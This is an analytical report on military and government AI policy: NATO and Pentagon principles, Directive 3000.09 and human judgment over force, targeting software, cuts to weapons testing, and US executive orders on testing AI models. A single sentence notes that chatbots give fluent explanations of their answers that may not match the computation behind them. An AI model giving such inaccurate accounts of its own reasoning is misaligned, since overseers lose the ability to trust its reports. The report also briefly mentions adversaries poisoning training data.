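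NATO's public record contains no AI strategy or AI policy from 2025 or 2026. Its main innovation documents since the revision are about adopting technology quickly. Under the Rapid Adoption Action Plan of June 2025, Allies aim to bring new technology products into their forces within 24 months. In NATO's *The Ankara Summit Declaration* (2026), leaders said they were "adopting powerful AI models" but did not mention responsible use. The declaration covers all of the alliance's business in six paragraphs, so the omission is weak evidence of a change in policy.

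### Why the US principle is called "traceable"

The Pentagon's 2020 principles include no principle called explainability. The closest is "traceable", and the department's tools for it are mostly documents. CSIAC's *The DoD's Approach to Responsible AI and the RAI Toolkit* (2024), a slide deck from a Pentagon information centre, lists data cards and model cards, which are short standard descriptions of a data set or a model. They record data sources, a model's limitations, the risks its developers identified and how the developers responded. A reader could learn from a model card that a classifier performs badly in snow, but not why it picked out a particular vehicle.

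When Pete Hegseth left the five principles out of his January 2026 strategy, he omitted a requirement for traceability. Explainability was not a separate principle, and the Department of War memorandum requires neither. The traceability principle survives in at least one working tool. According to an undated web page, the Responsible AI Toolkit, which the CDAO maintains, puts the "DoW AI Ethical Principles" into operation. The department began calling itself the Department of War only in 2025, so someone has revised the page since then, though perhaps before Hegseth signed the memorandum.

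As a NATO member, the United States also endorsed "explainability and traceability" in 2021 and again in 2024. That political commitment goes further, at least in name, than the US department's own principles. ICDS's *Europeanising NATO* (2026), a brief from an Estonian research centre, argues that the second Trump administration has "cast aside" many of the concerns behind NATO's strategy. It adds that European governments had assumed the AI-enabled weapons they buy from the United States would keep meeting the shared principles. Nobody has publicly cancelled traceability, so "cast aside" is too strong in that case. European buyers still have reason to worry, because they can test a finished weapon themselves but cannot recreate training records that the manufacturer did not keep or will not share.

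### Do neural networks make explanation impossible?

A common argument for dropping explainability is that the most capable AI systems cannot meet the requirement. They are large neural networks, and nobody can give a complete, human-readable reason for a particular output. On this view, a military would have to give up its best systems to enforce the requirement. Keeping it without enforcing it would teach staff to ignore principles, so proponents consider it more honest to delete explainability from the document.

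Nguyen's slides list "Still a black box" among the main challenges of military AI and describe it as affecting the trust of commanders, users and the public. Chatbots can make this opacity harder to notice because, when asked to explain an answer, they will produce a fluent reason that may not match the computation that led to the answer.

But the same slides list "Explainability and Traceability" as a current principle, and NATO endorsed it again two months later. NATO kept the requirement while its own staff were describing AI as a black box. It could do so partly because the requirement is so loose. NATO asked for systems that are "appropriately" understandable, and counted reviews and validation towards that. It never required a true and complete reason for every output, which is the kind of rule the argument from impossibility works against.

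Audit records and tests can also serve some of the purposes for which people want explanations. In the crane example, the records let the army find every other unit with the same version of the network and withdraw that version. They also show who accepted the label, which matters for accountability, and may help identify the gap in the training data. Test results are useful before anything goes wrong, because an analyst who knows that the network mislabels one vehicle in fifty, and one in five in fog, has a sound basis for deciding when to ask for a second look.

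Neither helps much with the case on the analyst's screen. The analyst cannot tell from an error rate of one in fifty whether this label is wrong, but might be able to tell from the reason for it. If the analyst could see that the network had reacted to the crane's boom, the mistake would be obvious. Sometimes the analyst can check an output without understanding the model. For example, a model that summarises intelligence reports can cite the passages it used, so that the analyst can compare the summary with them. This works when a person can read the evidence, but less well when the system has found a pattern in radar signals that no person can see.

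Testing and traceability are weakest as substitutes for explainability in the large commercial models that prompted the argument for replacing it. NATO's reliability principle relies on testing within "explicit, well-defined use cases". An image classifier has such cases, but the 2024 summary itself describes frontier models as "multi-purpose", and testers cannot cover everything staff will ask of them. Traceability is also limited, because a platform such as Maven can log which model answered which question, but only developers such as Mistral and Meta can document how they trained their models. A government that replaces explainability with traceability because of these models may therefore be unable to fully meet the new requirement either, unless it buys the documentation along with the model.

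Armed forces have a further reason to want explanations, because somebody may be trying to corrupt their systems. Kunertova (2026), in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, warns that foreign interference becomes difficult to tell from ordinary failure as AI-enabled systems grow more complex. An adversary might have poisoned the training data. Data records can help investigators find the poisoned data, and an explanation of the faulty output would suggest where to look. Kunertova also recommends that NATO keep its sensitive AI a black box "unexplainable by adversaries", as long as this does not erode accountability inside the alliance. NATO would then explain its systems to its own investigators but keep the explanations secret, so the public would have even less evidence of whether it applies the principle.

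## Human control over the use of force

An officer may be able to decide whether a weapon attacks a target without knowing why the weapon selected it. The main US rule on that decision is Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. Since 2012 it has required that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and a full revision in 2023 kept that phrase. In June 2026 Trump ordered another revision, but the Pentagon had not published one by early December.

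### What each standard requires

Military writers describe human control by a person's place in the "loop", the cycle in which a system finds, selects and attacks a target. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches the "loop" terms to the directive's categories.

- With a human in the loop, an operator chooses a particular radar or group of radars, and the weapon attacks only those. The directive calls such a weapon semi-autonomous. "Fire and forget" missiles belong here, although nobody steers them after launch, because a person chose the target.
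- With a human on the loop, the weapon selects and attacks radars itself while an operator watches and can halt an attack.
- With a human out of the loop, someone activates the weapon, which then finds and attacks radars without further intervention. This is full autonomy.

"Meaningful human control" comes from the international debate on autonomous weapons and has no agreed definition. Its supporters generally want a person to have enough time, and enough knowledge of the weapon, the target and the surroundings, to make a real decision about an attack. On that view, an operator who approves a list of targets without time to check them is in the loop but lacks meaningful control.

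The US human judgment standard is broader and looser than meaningful human control. According to the Congressional Research Service, it requires people to be involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, with appropriate care and in line with the law of war and the rules of engagement, but it does not require manual control of the weapon. A 2018 US government white paper called "appropriate" a flexible term because the right level of judgment can differ between weapons, operations and even functions of the same weapon. A commander might therefore meet the standard by sending an autonomous drone into a defined area for two hours, knowing which type of radar it attacks and what else is in the area, without seeing any individual target. Supporters of meaningful human control would disagree among themselves about whether that is enough.

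The directive does not require meaningful human control or even a human in the loop, though people often say it does, and it does not ban fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon has added to the confusion. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence official responding to a question about the coming revision said that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". That may describe how the military works today, but the directive has a category, and an approval process, for weapons with nobody in the loop. DiNapoli (2026) argues in *The End of the Loop* that the department should adopt meaningful human control, which would be unnecessary if its policy already required it.

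The standard still sets some requirements. Operators and commanders must have training and doctrine that help them understand what a system can and cannot do. The interface must be "readily understandable to trained operators", which is more specific than NATO's "appropriately understandable" because it identifies who has to understand. The weapon must finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or request further input from the operator.

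### Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and 2023

Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, issued the directive in November 2012. The Federation of American Scientists reported at the time that the directive's stated aim was to make failures that could lead to "unintended engagements" less likely and less harmful. Such failures include human error, software faults and enemy cyber attacks. The directive was therefore a safety policy from the beginning, and its human judgment clause was one of several precautions.

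The department reissued the directive on 25 January 2023. Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, reported the official explanation that technology, the department's structure and the security environment had changed, while the core of the policy had not.

| Subject | 2012 directive | 2023 directive |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | Weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | The same standard |
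| Senior review | Senior officials approve certain weapons before development and again before fielding | The same two stages, with reviewers' posts updated |
| Help with the review | Written guidelines | A flowchart for working out which weapons need senior approval, and a standing working group |
| AI ethics | Nothing, since the AI principles date from 2020 | AI in these weapons must be consistent with the ethical principles and the Responsible AI Pathway |

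The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a covered weapon before development begins. They must approve it again before fielding, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research. The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". The new working group, which includes lawyers, testers and the AI office, advises the reviewers.

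Supporters and critics of the revision agreed that it changed little. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office led the work, told Breaking Defense that it was "not a major policy change". Human Rights Watch (2023) also found no radical change, and therefore called the new text an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of these weapons.

The main practical gain was a clearer review procedure. Paul Scharre, an expert on military autonomy, told Breaking Defense that the old directive required a review of certain weapons without explaining how to start one. A programme manager in 2012 might not have known whom to approach. The flowchart and the working group made the requirement easier to follow, and probably made it easier to get an autonomous weapon approved. These effects don't conflict, because the department had never meant the review to be a ban.

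Outsiders cannot easily judge how strictly officials apply the review. When asked about particular weapons, the Pentagon told DefenseScoop (2023) that it could not comment on the process for any of them. Much also depends on how the department classifies a weapon. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, points out that the military fields some weapons as semi-autonomous although they can operate autonomously. If an operator can switch such a weapon into an autonomous mode, outsiders can learn little from its label about how much judgment a person will exercise in battle.

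### How the directive kept the AI principles in force

The directive's line on AI ethics seemed to add little in 2023, when the department's AI strategy also endorsed responsible AI. It became more important in January 2026, when Hegseth left the five ethical principles out of his strategy, because the directive remained in force and still required weapons programmes to follow them. In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service still listed consistency with the principles among the directive's requirements.

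The directive's "traceable" and "reliable" principles give a team building a drone with target-recognition software reason to keep auditable records of its training data and to define the uses for which it has tested the software. Hegseth's strategy gives the team no reason to do either. Because the 2023 revision added ethical principles to the directive itself, cancelling the original 2020 memorandum alone would not have removed them from weapons policy.

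The directive does not cover cyber weapons, unarmed platforms or systems that are not weapons, so it does not apply to software that an office buys to plan operations or rank targets. For those systems, the principles depend on the memoranda of 2020 and 2021. The directive is also not a statute, so Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board can apparently waive its requirements. Congress now requires notice of any waiver issued under the directive, but the department could argue that this does not include waivers from the board.

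The department could also simply remove the line when it next rewrites the directive.

### The order to rewrite the directive

NSPM-11, Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026, deals with the directive in only one sentence, which gave Hegseth 90 days to update it and requires yearly reviews. The stated aims are to keep up with AI's changing capabilities and to ensure the deliberate adoption of systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The update must also fit the memorandum's general policy, which has four headings: adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability.

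Trump's memorandum does not mention the human judgment standard. Its only reference to human oversight is a complaint that competitors use AI "with little regard for" it. The complaint implies that the United States should do better, but does not specify which safeguards the Pentagon should keep. The Secretary could keep, strengthen or delete the human judgment clause and still comply with the order.

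The phrase about the chain of command could point to a weaker standard. Using a weapon arguably complies with the chain of command if the right officer authorised it, even if that officer had little idea how the weapon would behave. Under the human judgment standard, the officer must also understand the weapon's limits and decide that using it is appropriate. But Trump may have been thinking of suppliers, because elsewhere in the memorandum he barred companies from being able to disable systems that troops depend on. If so, the phrase is about who gives orders to the military and has no bearing on human judgment. The Council on Foreign Relations, introducing comments by Nguyen and Horowitz, described the memorandum as placing accountability for AI inside the military chain of command instead of with external regulators, which is compatible with either reading.

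CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive has never had a fixed revision cycle before. Yearly reviews make sense for a technology that changes this fast. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, told NOTUS that an AI policy can be out of date within six months. But yearly reviews also give each administration more opportunities to weaken the directive in small steps that attract little attention. A law passed for the 2024 fiscal year gives Congress some protection against that by requiring the Secretary to notify the defence committees of any change within 30 days, describe it and explain the reasons. The law does not require the explanation to be public.

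### The end of Biden's list of prohibited uses

Trump rescinded Biden's 2024 National Security Memorandum 25 and its "associated guidance". The Biden White House had issued a framework alongside the memorandum that listed what national security agencies must not do with AI. They could not use it to track people solely for exercising their constitutional rights, or to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff. They also had to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

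Trump did not name the framework, but it is the most obvious example of associated guidance, so the list almost certainly lost its force on 5 June. Some of the listed acts are still unlawful, since the Constitution limits what the government may do to people for their speech. The new memorandum also bans using AI for censorship or unlawful surveillance, but its public text contains no rule on casualty estimates or nuclear weapons.

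Trump also ordered a new policy on governing AI in national security systems and a classified annex, both due within 90 days. Either could restore some of the prohibitions, although he did not ask for a list of forbidden uses. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, objected in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy law. This is fair insofar as a general promise to obey the law gives officials less guidance than a list of specific prohibitions. It does not show that agencies have begun doing what was previously prohibited.

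### What has happened since the deadline

The 90-day deadline passed on 3 September 2026. The public record up to early December contains no new version of the directive. *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026), published almost three weeks after the deadline, still treats the January 2023 text as current and uses the senior review in that text as its main example. The human judgment clause and the line on the ethical principles therefore remain unchanged in the latest public version. The department may have a draft, or it may have missed the deadline.

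Militaries want to retrain AI models on fresh battlefield data, but checking one version can take longer than building the next. Wood and Hamilton argue that this mismatch causes the most trouble at the directive's senior review, and they propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defence companies so that the review can run alongside development. This doesn't require changing the human judgment clause. Someone who wanted faster approvals could also leave the clause alone and shorten the process that checks whether a weapon complies with it. The clause would then offer less protection, even if its wording stayed the same from one version of the directive to the next.

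The number of weapons that need checking is likely to grow. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to combine the military's scattered drone efforts. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that officials want to nominate its commander by 7 January and reach initial capability by 1 October 2027. The memo describes the command's mission as rapidly building cheap unmanned systems at scale and "winning the cost exchange", meaning destroying expensive weapons with cheap ones. The mission statement does not mention human judgment, but such statements do not usually repeat standing policy, so the omission reveals little about how the command will use its weapons.

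### Senator Gallego's objections

A week after Trump signed the order, Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth that 90 days might be too short to analyse how changes to the directive would affect American troops (Gallego, 2026). Most of his letter is about military risk. He warned that a hastily fielded weapon might kill US or allied soldiers, or civilians in a country that hosts US forces. The host government might then restrict American bases or flights. An adversary that understood this could trick a poorly tested weapon into causing such an incident.

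Gallego asked Hegseth to answer six questions by 26 June. He asked, among other things, how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, whether the Pentagon had briefed allies on autonomous weapons in their territory, and whether the group developing these weapons had its own staff working on civilian harm. His question on friendly fire included targeting recommendations from AI software, although the directive does not cover software that is not part of a weapon. He had not received a reply when he spoke to NOTUS the following week. In that interview, he also argued on moral grounds that taking humans out of the decision makes it easier to kill people and so easier to go to war.

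Gallego was objecting to a text that nobody outside the Pentagon had seen, so his letter asked for safeguards "under any revision" that speeds up fielding, compresses testing or limits human judgment. Horowitz was less worried about the revision itself. He told NOTUS that the 2023 text was already written to adapt to new technology, and that he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. Their disagreement is partly about incentives. Commanders have good reason to avoid weapons that might hit their own troops, but less reason to consider harm to a host country's civilians or damage to future basing agreements. Gallego's argument is strongest on this point. Both thought Congress should be involved, and Horowitz said that legislation on human judgment could make a difference.

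### The Senate committee's draft

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill on 10 June, five days after Trump's order. According to the Arms Control Association, the sections on autonomous weapons largely follow a bill by Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the Republican majority accepted. These sections would write the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" from Pentagon policy into law, so the Pentagon could no longer remove it by issuing a new directive.

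The committee also tried to make the phrase more precise. Covered systems would have to:

- allow human operators to supervise them, and give those operators adequate monitoring data;
- include ways to intervene or end an attack, with a fail-safe that enables manual control;
- keep records of the data and logic behind target selection;
- comply with international law, the rules of engagement and Pentagon policy.

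NOTUS reported that the bill still does not detail what human judgment would look like. That is right in one sense, because most of these requirements describe what the machine must make possible. None specifies how long a commander must think, or how much they must know, before using force.

The requirements on supervision and intervention could still change the standard a great deal, because a strict reading would require every covered weapon to have a human on the loop. The existing directive allows weapons that operate without one, and the main military argument for such weapons is that they can keep working when an enemy jams communications. A drone that has lost its radio link cannot send monitoring data or receive an order to stop. Congress would therefore be restricting fully autonomous weapons, unless the Pentagon read "allow" to mean that a drone must be open to supervision only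 while the link works. The committee also urged the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous technology, which makes that looser reading more likely.

Two further provisions overlap with Biden's list of prohibited uses, which Trump rescinded by memorandum. One bans autonomous systems and AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It does not cover using AI to choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed banning in a separate bill. The other stops the military from using AI to track constitutionally protected groups or individuals in the United States. A president could not cancel these provisions that way.

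The bill had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS reported on it in June. The Institute for Law & AI describes autonomous weapons provisions in the draft defence bills and reports that negotiations over them are continuing. Until Congress passes a final version, the human judgment standard is a policy that the Pentagon can change.

### Targeting software

Much of the military's current AI helps people choose targets but does not fire weapons. In June 2026, Bloomberg reported on internal documents about a revision of the Pentagon's classified targeting doctrine. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026), which relays Bloomberg's story, reports that the department approved the new version in April, opening the way to greater use of AI in designating targets.

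Hegseth has said that AI does not make lethal decisions. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, as writing in March that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot". These assurances are compatible with Bloomberg's account. Software can find a building, label it as a military site and place it near the top of a list before an officer approves the strike. The officer then makes the final decision, but the software has determined which buildings the officer considers and what the officer believes about them.

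The value of the final human decision depends on how much checking goes into it. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe an Army demonstration in which 20 people using the Maven targeting platform did work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. If the workload was the same, each person handled a hundred times as much. Some of the work that disappeared was probably clerical, such as copying coordinates from one system to another, and losing it does no harm. But some may have been checking by a second or third analyst. At a hearing in Washington in September, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate the results (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The hearing followed a strike that hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran, in the early days of the US war there.

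Directive 3000.09 does little about this problem, because targeting software on its own is not a weapon system. CSIS proposes widening the directive's principle by changing its definitions so that the whole "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, counts as a weapon system in its own right. The Senate draft would have a similar effect by forbidding the military to plan attacks with AI unless people exercise appropriate levels of judgment. Under either change, an approval given in seconds could break the rules, whereas now it is mainly a matter for the law of war and a commander's own orders.

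### Britain's two phrases

*Ambitious, safe, responsible*, the British Ministry of Defence's 2022 AI policy, states Britain's position as "meaningful human control… through context-appropriate human involvement". "Meaningful human control" is the international term that the United States avoids. In November 2024 the ministry issued version 1.1 of Joint Service Publication 936, its rules for dependable AI across the armed forces. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, gives the standard in that publication as "appropriate human oversight".

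"Oversight" sounds weaker than "control", since a person can oversee a process without directing it. Britain's 2022 commitment to meaningful human control still stands, however, because The Cove presents that policy as part of the wider framework around the 2024 rules. The newer phrase could weaken the commitment in practice, because officers and engineers are more likely to work from the detailed rules than from a general policy.

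The 2022 wording is also more flexible than it looks. It makes control depend on human involvement that suits the context, much as the US standard makes judgment depend on what is "appropriate". NATO's phrase, "appropriate levels of judgment and care", is equally flexible. A British official could therefore endorse meaningful human control at the United Nations and still approve a weapon that meets the Pentagon's standard.

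## Testing before deployment

A commander needs to know how a weapon tends to behave to judge when to use it, and learns this mostly from other people's tests. Most AI strategies promise some kind of testing. These promises can be compared by who does the testing, when, against what standard, and who may waive it.

A revision to an AI strategy can weaken testing without changing the sentence "we test our AI," because that sentence can be true of very different arrangements. Suppose an agency buys software that flags suspicious benefit claims. Under the original strategy, an office that neither built nor bought the software must test it before launch on the agency's own past claims, and only a senior official can waive the test, in writing. Under the revised strategy, the vendor tests the software after launch, against a measure the vendor chose, and any manager can skip the test.

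### Testing as a "blocker"

Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026, which listed test and evaluation as a blocker, directly changes two of the four parts. His Barrier Removal Board can waive any test that no statute requires. The target of fielding suppliers' newest models within 30 days of release limits the timing, because any tests after release must fit into that period along with security approval and installation. The Department of War memorandum makes the target "a primary procurement criterion" for future purchases. It sets no minimum test for a new model and does not assign anyone to carry one out.

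According to Air University, Hegseth said in the speech launching the strategy that the department now treated barriers such as test and evaluation as "operational risks", and added, "we are blowing up these barriers."

The memorandum calls for "continuous field experimentation", in which operators try new AI and send feedback "within days not years". This moves much of the testing from before deployment to after it. That is reasonable for a chatbot that drafts supply requests, because users will notice most errors and a bad draft does little harm. With software that ranks targets, the first sign of a fault may be a strike on the wrong building. The memorandum does not distinguish between these cases. Bryan Clark, a defence analyst at the Hudson Institute, asked in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What to Watch as Pentagon Implements AI, Innovation Reforms* how the military would know that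 a system's results were accurate enough to use in decisions.

Trump's national security memorandum of June 2026 again told agencies to test and evaluate their AI. A board that Hegseth created presumably cannot waive an instruction from the president.

### What the law still requires

The board also cannot waive the testing rules in Title 10 of the US Code, which covers the armed forces. A major weapons programme may not go beyond low-rate initial production, a first limited batch, until it has completed operational testing, in which ordinary troops use the weapon in realistic conditions. Title 10 also requires live-fire tests, in which testers shoot at a vehicle or aircraft to see whether it and its crew survive, or fire a munition to see whether it destroys its target.

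An independent official, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), approves the plans for operational tests and reports on the results. The tests take place before full production and assess whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. The Secretary of Defense can waive full live-fire testing only by certifying to Congress that it would be unreasonably expensive and impractical.

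Congress created the director's office in 1983, after scandals over weapons such as the M16 rifle and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun. The director reports to both the Secretary and Congress, and must give Congress an unclassified version of any classified report. According to a letter that Senator Warren's office (2026) released on behalf of members of the armed services committees, the defence act for the 2026 fiscal year requires the Secretary to request enough money for the office to carry out its legal duties.

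Congress wrote these rules with ships, aircraft and missiles in mind. They cover target-recognition software inside a new fighter, because the fighter is a major programme, but not a commercial chatbot that the Pentagon buys as a service. Many new weapons also go through the "middle tier of acquisition", a fast route to prototypes and early fielding that is outside the test office's formal mandate, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Testing is therefore required only by policy for much of the military's AI, and the board can waive that requirement.

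### The cuts to the Pentagon's test office

Hegseth had already used the distinction between law and policy to shrink the test office. In May 2025, eight months before the AI memorandum, he ordered it to eliminate "non-statutory or redundant functions" and cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30. Of the 126 posts, 106 were filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

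The office had recovered to 45 posts by January 2026, according to figures in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The cyber assessment programme had nine posts, one fewer than before the cuts, while the land warfare group had five, down from 19. The office did not bring back its directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, which Defense News lists among the units that were closed.

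GAO's audit, published on 30 June 2026, found several effects on the office's work:

- Its action officers, who each assess particular weapons, took on more programmes, some of them in fields they did not know. Electronic warfare was one gap.
- They lost access to test data for about two months, because a contractor managed the data and its work had stopped.
- They had less secure workspace for overseeing classified programmes.
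- The number of programmes on the oversight list fell from 265 in the 2024 fiscal year to 173 in 2025. It had been between 237 and 266 since 2021.
- In February 2026 the list included only 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier efforts, although the office had received $10.6 million in 2024 to watch more of them.

The cuts had less effect than the shorter list suggests. Some programmes left the list because they had finished testing, merged or ended, and others because the office decided they no longer needed oversight. The most serious warning, that weapons could reach troops with "undocumented" shortfalls, comes from the action officers. They have an interest in a larger office, but they are also among the people best placed to see what it misses. GAO did not report any case of a faulty weapon reaching troops. The audit was not specifically about AI, but the same officers oversee the testing of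 AI in major weapons.

Hegseth expected to save $300 million a year by removing functions that the law did not require. The opening statement at a July 2025 Senate Armed Services Committee hearing (2025) supported the change, on the grounds that it returned the office to its "original statutory purpose" after the office had become a bureaucratic obstacle. GAO agreed that some processes had become simpler. But it also found that the office had less capacity to oversee all 173 remaining programmes, including major ones, which suggests that the cuts removed more than extra work. By May 2026 the office had also missed a deadline to tell Congress how the reorganisation had affected testing.

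Testing has become harder for the public to check. In their letter of 12 August, the lawmakers said that all the office's unclassified annual reports had gone from its website by 31 July. They urged Hegseth to restore the reports and reverse the cuts, citing the fall to 30 posts but not the later recovery to 45.

In December 2025, GAO had suggested another way to deal with the delays that testing can cause, which was to bring testers in early, test in repeated rounds, use virtual copies of a system and collect users' feedback throughout. Military.com's article *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* reports that the department and the services fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one. According to the lawmakers' letter, they had carried out none of them by August 2026. User feedback is also a large part of Hegseth's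 AI strategy, but GAO wanted it in addition to independent tests before fielding.

### NATO's test centres

NATO's language on testing, by contrast, grew stronger. In the 2021 summary of its AI strategy, national test centres "could support NATO's AI ambition" under a planned innovation programme, the Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic (DIANA). The 2024 revision calls for the main elements of an alliance-wide system of testing, evaluation, verification and validation, and those elements "will utilize" DIANA's test centres. Breaking Defense, which compared the two passages, called the newer one much more detailed and directive.

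The 2024 summary is firmer about who tests and against what. The tests should take place in the centres of the DIANA network, and Allied facilities "need to be able to determine" whether an application is safe and follows NATO's principles of responsible use. This requires the capacity to test, but NATO's public text does not require member countries to send a system to a centre before using it, and it sets no deadline for the network. Because NATO's certification standard is unpublished, it is also unclear what counts as following the principles.

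The same revision left out the 2021 promise to assess each system's risks or impacts before deployment, though its passages on test centres, read alone, suggest that NATO strengthened testing.

### Executive Order 14110

US civilian policy covers both the AI that agencies use and the AI that companies build. Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 addressed both and contained more than 100 requirements for federal agencies.

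The order mainly required companies to report to the government. It used the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. Developers of the largest models, at first those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, had to report their training runs and the results of their red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Boak (2024), in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*, reported the start of this scheme in January 2024. The companies did the testing themselves. The government's standards institute, NIST, was to write guidance on how to do it, but the order set no pass mark and did not forbid the release of a model that did badly.

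Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which ended the reporting duty. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which called for an AI action plan and for changes to the budget office's rules on how agencies use AI. Those rules stayed in place after the rescission until the budget office replaced them in April, according to the timeline in a 2025 GAO report.

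### The budget office's two memoranda

The Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-24-10 in March 2024 and replaced it with M-25-21 on 3 April 2025. Both apply to civilian and military agencies but exempt national security systems, so neither covers weapons.

M-24-10 distinguished "safety-impacting" AI, which could significantly affect people's safety, from "rights-impacting" AI, which could significantly affect matters such as their civil rights or access to benefits. M-25-21 merged the two categories into "high-impact AI", meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. It kept most of the duties that applied to the earlier categories.

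| Duty | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | Test in conditions as close as possible to real use; do not use the AI if the results fail to show benefits and controlled risks | Test before deployment and plan for risks, reflecting expected real-world outcomes; use other methods if the code or data are not available | Kept, with a less exact standard |
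| Impact assessment | Before use; covers purpose, benefits, risks and data | Before use; also covers costs and a schedule for reassessment, and an official must accept the risk | Kept and extended |
| Independent evaluation | A separate duty, for an agency office not directly involved in development | Part of the impact assessment, by a reviewer inside the agency who was not directly involved | Relocation |
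| Monitoring | Continuous, with a human review of risks at least once a year | Continuous, with periodic human review | Weakening |
| Human oversight | Identify decisions the AI may not make without extra oversight; a fail-safe where people cannot step in at once | Oversight suited to the use; a fail-safe when practicable | Weakening |
| People affected | Notice of adverse decisions, a human appeal and, where practicable, a way to opt out | A human appeal or other remedy | Notice and opt-out removed |
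| Waivers | The agency's chief AI officer, in writing, if compliance would raise overall risk or seriously impede critical operations | The same grounds, plus an exemption for limited pilots | Wider exceptions |

M-24-10 also had duties on equity and discrimination, which M-25-21 dropped.

The 2025 memorandum mostly keeps the testing duty. Under both memoranda, an agency that uses software to flag benefit claims must test it before relying on it, assess its effects, have someone other than its developers review it, and keep monitoring it. The 2025 text also adds a requirement for cases where a vendor will not show its code or data. The agency must then test in another way, for example by putting questions to the system and checking its answers. This requirement matters more as agencies buy commercial models.

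The agency has more discretion over the details, though. Under M-24-10, poor test results were a reason not to use the software. The 2025 testing clause doesn't say this, and the decision is left to the official who accepts the risk. The agency can also run the software as a small pilot first, without meeting every minimum practice. Pilots are a sensible way to learn how a system behaves, but a wrongly flagged claim in a pilot can still delay a claimant's money.

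The Pentagon's ethical principles survived in an older text, but the duties that OMB left out did not, because M-25-21 replaced all of M-24-10. M-24-10 required agencies to meet its practices by December 2024 or stop using the AI. M-25-21 also required agencies to comply or stop, but extended the deadline to April 2026. An agency that had missed the first deadline could therefore have kept using the AI for another year without missing the second.

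### Voluntary tests of companies' models

OMB's rules apply only to AI that the government uses. After January 2025, no federal rule replaced the reporting duty on developers. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that the Commerce Department's testing centre evaluate leading models for national security risks in partnership with their developers. The centre could do this under agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI had signed with NIST in 2024, which gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that such agreements did not include all the leading companies or provide for public transparency about the tests.

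In May 2026, Trump called off the signing of a draft order that proposed a mandatory 90-day review before release, because he feared it would weaken the American lead, according to The Next Web. On 2 June he signed a narrower order, Executive Order 14409. Under its text in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), developers can choose to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. Tom's Hardware described this less precisely as 30 days before any wider release. The public release may come later than the release to partners.

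The four parts look very different from those in Biden's order.

| Part | Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Executive Order 14409 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests | The developer, which reports its results | The government |
| When | During development; no fixed period before release | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners |
| Standard | NIST guidance on red-teaming, with no pass mark | A classified benchmark of hacking ability |
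| Way out | None for developers above the threshold | A developer can decline to take part |

The newer order imposes a weaker obligation, and it expressly rules out using its provisions to create a licensing or approval requirement. It goes further in one respect, because officials who can run their own tests on a model depend less on what its developer reports. But the benchmark measures only whether a model is good at hacking. A model could pass without anyone in government checking whether it helps people make biological weapons or gives intelligence analysts reliable answers. The Congressional Research Service sees this as part of a shift from AI safety to AI security. It also notes that the administration separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, so the government has been willing to intervene without a general testing law.

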